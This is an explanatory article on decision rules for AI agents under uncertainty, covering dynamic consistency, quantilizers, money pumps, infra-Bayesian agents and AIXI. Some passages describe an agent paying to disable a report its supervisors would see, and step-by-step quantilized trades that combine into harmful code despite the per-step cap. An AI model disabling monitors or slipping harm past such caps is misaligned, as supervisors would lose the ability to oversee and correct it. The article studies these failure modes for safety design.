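A developer can also build a quantilizer by drawing *N* answers and picking one at random from the best *m*. This raises no answer's probability by a factor of more than *N*/*m*, so choosing from the best 10 of 100 has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer and takes as many samples as best-of-100. Longer tasks are harder because the cap multiplies when an agent quantilizes each step separately. In a comment thread on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, an author who proposes risk-averse AI systems says that training a network to quantilize without drawing and scoring many candidates each time is an open problem.

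## Repeated decisions: changing plans, refused information and exploitability

The four rules describe a single choice of policy, but many agents choose again after each new observation. Decision theorists call an agent *dynamically consistent* if the plan it judged best at the start is still the one it prefers at every later point. An agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule has this property. So does a Laplace agent, provided it updates its equal starting probabilities rather than resetting them after every observation. Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax-regret agents can be dynamically inconsistent.

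### A robot that abandons its plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that preferring known to unknown probabilities leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd or irrational. Their examples involve coloured balls in an urn, but the same numbers can describe a repair robot.

A robot is repairing a machine that has exactly one fault. The fault is in the battery with probability 1/3 and in either the motor or the sensor with probability 2/3, but how the 2/3 divides between those two is unknown. The robot first tests the sensor. If the sensor is faulty, the robot repairs it and earns 10 points. If the sensor is fine, the robot has time to replace either the battery or the motor, and earns 10 points if it picks the faulty part.

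| Plan if the sensor is fine | Chance of success at the start | Chance once the sensor has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the motor | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Replace the battery | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

At the start, a maximin robot plans to replace the motor. That plan succeeds if the fault is in the sensor or the motor, so it is worth 6.67 points however the 2/3 probability is split between them. The battery plan could be worth as little as 3.33. Once the sensor passes, the robot applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its uncertainty set. If a motor fault had prior probability *p*, the battery is at fault with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + *p*), which is between 1/3 and 1. Replacing the motor might therefore have no chance of working, while replacing the battery has at least a 1/3 chance, so the robot replaces the battery instead.

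The motor plan was attractive because it could succeed in two ways, and a lower chance of a motor fault meant a higher chance of a sensor fault. Once the sensor passes, these two chances no longer balance each other.

A robot that doesn't foresee this can lose points without gaining anything. Suppose it can commit to the battery plan at no loss or give up 1 point to leave the choice open. It gives up the point because it intends to replace the motor, and then it replaces the battery anyway. It ends up 1 point worse off in every world than if it had committed, so two choices that each look reasonable together violate strong domination. It would have given up any amount up to 3.33 points to leave the choice open.

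### Paying not to know

A robot that does foresee its change of mind may instead refuse free information. Suppose it can switch off the test report, so that the test still repairs a faulty sensor but the robot never learns the result. It knows it will replace the motor, which is worth 6.67 points, if the report is off, and the battery, which is worth 3.33, if the report is on. It would therefore give up as much as 3.33 points to switch the report off.

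In this example the robot wastes only the fee. The same behavior would be dangerous if the report also went to the robot's supervisors, because the robot would then have a reason to disable a monitor, even if it had nothing to hide.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refuses to look at available data should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects basic trade-offs. A theory can have any two of three properties: complete freedom in how agents treat unknown probabilities, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, which means that choices depend only on what can still happen. In Siniscalchi's view, the robot pays to switch off the report because this lets it carry out its preferred plan, not because it dislikes information. If the robot could bind itself to any plan, information could never hurt it, because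 it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

Siniscalchi also points out that the information in this example is useless even to an agent that can commit, because the second repair matters only if the sensor is fine. In a variant, the information is useful to such an agent. Without the report, the robot must choose between a package that repairs the sensor and the battery, which guarantees 3.33 points, and one that repairs only the motor, which guarantees nothing. With the report, a robot that can commit could repair the sensor if it is at fault and the motor otherwise, which guarantees 6.67 points. A robot that can't commit knows it would replace the battery once the sensor had passed, so the report doesn't improve its guarantee of 3.33 points.

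The two sides also disagree about whether wanting to commit is reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may flush away cigarettes, because addiction is a physical fact, but they argue that a way of handling uncertainty is a mental construct that a person can change. Siniscalchi answers that if people still hold a preference after thinking it over, theorists should accept it as theirs. That is a good defence of a person's choices, but a much weaker one of a machine's, because its designers chose the rule and can replace it if it makes the machine avoid useful information.

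### Sticking to the plan

The simplest remedy is for the robot to do what it planned. It then replaces the motor, keeps its guarantee of 6.67 points and has no reason to refuse the report.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent takes sunk costs into account. Suppose the robot can repair the sensor only if it first buys a kit. If the kit costs less than 3.33 points, the robot buys it and plans to replace the motor. If the kit costs more, the robot doesn't buy it and plans to replace the battery. Two robots, one with a kit and one without, might then both find that the sensor works. They would replace different parts, even though they have the same information and the same possible gains from then on.

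Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose getting this result by discarding the distributions that would make the agent change its plan. The robot with the kit drops every distribution that gives motor faults an overall probability below 1/6, while the other robot keeps them all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it extraordinary that two agents would draw different conclusions from identical evidence because of money already spent.

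In a machine, this fault is mostly a matter of inelegance, because the robot that sticks to its plan has the better guarantee. Many trained systems do this by default, because training produces a complete rule for what to do after each observation and the deployed system follows it without solving the problem again. Systems that recalculate as they go, or that meet a situation their plan did not cover, risk reversing their decisions.

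### Epstein and Schneider's condition

A designer can also prevent reversals by changing the uncertainty set. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) proves that an agent that follows maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and its set of distributions is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with another's for what follows always gives a distribution in the set.

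The repair robot's set fails this test. In one of its distributions the sensor is never at fault, and in another the motor never is. Combining the first distribution's probabilities for the sensor test with the second's probabilities for what follows produces a distribution in which the battery is always at fault, although its known probability is 1/3. Once the set includes such combinations, the motor plan's worst case falls from 6.67 points to 0, while the battery plan's stays at 3.33. The robot then plans from the start to replace the battery, and keeps that plan.

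The motor plan works two times in three under every distribution the designers consider possible. If the 10 points stand for preventing a fire, consistency halves the robot's guaranteed chance of preventing one, from 2/3 to 1/3. In Epstein and Schneider's own urn example, the limits on the unknown probabilities are narrower and the loss is smaller. The known 2/3 chance counts as 4/9 after the enlargement, just below the alternative's 1/2.

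They accept that consistency is problematic in such cases, but argue that it comes naturally in many others. If an agent thinks that a price rises with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step, whatever happened before, its set is rectangular from the start. The order of observations matters too. If the repair robot tested the battery first, its original set would already be rectangular, because the only known probability would then concern the first observation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not depend on information arriving in a convenient order. But engineers can sometimes choose the order, and reordering the robot's tests has no drawback.

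### Why regret resists backward planning

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step. This is difficult with minimax regret, because regret can depend on options that the agent has already given up.

The earlier example of menu dependence shows the problem when the options come in sequence. The agent first either takes C = (0, 10) or continues. If it continues, it chooses between A = (8, 0) and B = (4, 3). We assume that it cannot randomize.

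| Method | Result | Largest regret against all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all three at the start and stick to the plan | B | 7 |
| Plan backwards | C | 8 |
| Compare all three at the start, then compare again later | A | 10 |

At the second step, A has the smaller regret if regret is calculated over only A and B. A backward planner foresees that it will choose A, so it compares A with C and takes C, because C's regret is 8 and A's is 10. An agent that doesn't look ahead continues to the second step to get B, then switches to A, which has the largest regret of the three.

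Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret out of their critique, but note in a footnote that the difficulty goes away if the regret is built into the final payoffs. Here that means keeping the original benchmarks of 8 and 10 at the second step, which makes B the better choice. The designer must then know the best achievable return in every world before the agent starts. Minimax regret with fixed benchmarks is maximin with shifted payoffs, so the agent can still change its plan as the repair robot did. The loss can be large, as in the betting example of Beukman and colleagues.

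### Quantilizing each step or the whole sequence

Quantilizers have a related problem that can be much more dangerous. Taylor illustrates it with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform, and *q* here is 1/8.

If the agent quantilizes the pair of games together, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those with a total of at least 1.5. Quantilizing each game separately limits it to pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875, and only 1/64 of all pairs meet that condition. If the entire hidden cost falls on those pairs, the separate quantilizer has 64 times the base distribution's expected cost, while the joint quantilizer has 8 times. However, the separate quantilizer earns more, averaging 1.875 against 1.67.

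If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the cost factor over *n* steps can reach (1/*q*)ⁿ. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 such games, the agent would need a *q* of about 0.977 in each, so it would do little more than imitate and would earn about 51 points. A joint 0.1-quantilizer would earn about 55 points with the same cap, but it has to compare whole sequences of 100 moves.

Separate quantilizing is safe if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs for each step. Each step then has at most 1/*q* times its base cost, and so does the total. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended this case to Markov decision processes by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function. The best policy then needs only the current state to choose an action, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, as in ordinary planning.

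But the harm from a series of actions is not always the sum of the harms from each action. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet the trades could form harmful code that random trading would almost never produce. Designers who quantilize step by step therefore need a reason to believe that a combination of harmless steps cannot cause harm.

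### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be exploited. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money pump is a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers it would face.

The simplest agent to exploit is one whose preferences form a cycle. The earlier agent that computes regret for two options at a time is an example: it prefers A = (10, 3, 0) to B = (0, 8, 3), B to C = (5, 0, 9), and C to A. Suppose it holds A. In the standard money pump, someone offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A if the agent also pays a fee. An agent that considers each offer separately and accepts all three ends up with A again, but has paid the fee.

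Planning ahead blocks this version. The agent foresees that it would accept the last offer, so accepting the second one would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C, so it stops after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the order:

1. The first offer is to pay the fee and keep A, which ends the matter.
2. If the agent declines, it can swap A for B, which also ends the matter.
3. If it declines again, it can swap A for C.

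At the third offer, the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first is a choice between A minus the fee and B, so the agent pays the fee. With these numbers it would pay almost 2.5 points, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

The result depends on how the agent computes regret. If it counts every outcome it could still reach, not only the one it expects, C has the smallest maximum regret at each offer, so the agent declines twice, takes C and pays nothing.

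Maximin produces no such cycles, but *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) describes a money pump that exploits agents who use it. The agent prefers betting that a fair coin lands heads to betting that an event of unknown probability occurs, and also prefers betting against heads to betting against the event. In the setup, the agent will learn whether the two "match", meaning that either the coin lands heads and the event occurs, or neither happens.

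1. After "match", a bet on heads and a bet on the event pay the same, so the agent is indifferent.
2. After "no match", it might find the bet on the event at least as good. Then it does so after either message, although it preferred heads at the start.
3. Otherwise it strictly prefers heads after "no match". But in that case a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against the event, and a bet on the event pays the same as a bet against heads. The agent therefore prefers betting against the event, which reverses its other initial preference.

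Suppose a maximin agent holds the bet, which pays 10 points on heads, and the event could have any probability. The agent values the bet at 5 points at first. After either message, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent would value the bet at 0 and sell it for 1 point. Because it foresees this, it would pay up to 4 points now to keep the bet and avoid both the message and the sale, even though it could keep the bet for free by ignoring both.

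### What exploitability proves

Results like these are often called coherence theorems. They do not fully establish the common claim that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is open to guaranteed loss, and that capable agents will therefore come to maximize it.

First, these arguments require that an option's merits depend only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability, and argues that an agent that rejects it by being *resolute* (sticking to a plan) faces other problems. Elga and Gustafsson need a similar assumption, that the agent ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out. An agent that remembers which offers it declined can refuse any deal that would complete a pump, even if its preferences form a cycle.

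An agent that picks a complete policy at the start and follows it is also safe. A policy of paying for something the agent could have kept for free does worse in every world than a policy of declining all offers. All four rules satisfy strong domination, so none would select the paying policy. Only an agent that reapplies its rule at each step is vulnerable.

A money pump is also only a possible situation. It rarely arises unless someone sets it up, but an agent that trades online may meet people who will. The losses in the examples above are bounded and consist of wasted reward. They become dangerous if an attacker can use a series of acceptable offers to take away something the agent needs for safe operation, such as its battery reserve. Gustafsson's case is also incomplete by its own standard, because he finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but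 only a near money pump for continuity.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, has an agent learn in a way that keeps it to its plan. Like maxmin expected utility, the theory scores a policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses, but each hypothesis also includes an *offset*, a number that represents the value of the possibilities that observation has ruled out.

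In the repair robot example, suppose the sensor passes, and let *p* again be the overall probability of a motor fault. The ruled-out case, a faulty sensor, had probability 2/3 − *p* and was worth 10 points, so the offset is 10 × (2/3 − *p*). Replacing the motor adds 10*p*, for a total of 6.67 whatever *p* is. Replacing the battery adds 3.33, for a total of 10 − 10*p*, which could be as low as 3.33. The robot therefore replaces the motor as planned. Rescaling the totals afterwards does not change the ranking. The robot is still sensitive to sunk costs, because without the repair kit the offset is 0 and the robot replaces the battery.

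*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In the main test, the agent chose repeatedly between two gambling machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The agent used maximin to handle uncertainty about whether the world was risky, and ordinary probabilities to handle uncertainty about which machine was better. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that maximize expected reward.

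| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without an estimate of how common risky worlds were, but in mostly safe worlds it nearly always played the worse machine. The comparison also overstates the agent's advantage. The regret figures imply that the trapped machine caused a catastrophe in about 1% of plays. At that rate, a Bayesian agent would avoid the machine once it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4%, so much of the protection would come from not being extremely confident of safety.

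In another test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box behind. The agent chose the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy, because it evaluates whole policies and accounts for the predictor's response to them. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning. All their tests involve single-step problems, so the main advantage of the update rule, keeping to a plan over several steps, is still untested.

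### A pessimist that asks for help

Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, solves its maximin problem again at every step, using the models that are most probable at that point. It evaluates each plan as though it will follow that plan to the end, so it could give up reward to keep a choice open and then switch to another plan, as the first repair robot did.

The agent limits the damage by asking a mentor for help. At each step it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It asks for help if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.8, the worst-case value is 0.3 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks 25% of the time. It also asks whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

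Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. As evidence accumulates, the models the agent considers come to agree with the truth about the results of its own behaviour, so it has less reason to reverse its plans. Inconsistency therefore wastes some of this agent's reward early on, but it doesn't undermine the guarantee against causing unprecedented events, which covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't require consistent plans. Both guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's models.

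### When the probabilities do not add up to one

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop making predictions, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two ways to interpret the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent's history ends, which the paper calls death, or it could be total ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent considers every way of distributing it among the possible continuations.

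Suppose an action leads to outcomes worth 10 and 4 with probability 40% each, and the remaining 20% is unassigned. If the missing 20% is the probability of death, and death is worth 0, the action is worth 5.6. If it represents ignorance, a cautious calculation assigns it to the worse outcome, and the action is worth 6.4. Wyeth and Hutter do the cautious calculation with the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging when probabilities are incomplete. They show that AIXI's standard value function is a special case, so this kind of caution was already compatible with the ordinary agent.

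Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and the choice between the two readings can affect safety. Suppose the agent could instead take an action worth 7 for certain, which it would choose under both readings. Now subtract 12 points from every outcome except death, which stays at 0, so that the certain action is worth −5. Under the ignorance reading the other action is worth −5.6, and the agent still chooses the certain one. Under the death reading the other action is worth −4, and the agent now prefers it even though it might end the agent's history. Earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found such suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. If an agent controlling a vehicle or a crane prefers to end its own history, it could be a serious danger to people nearby.
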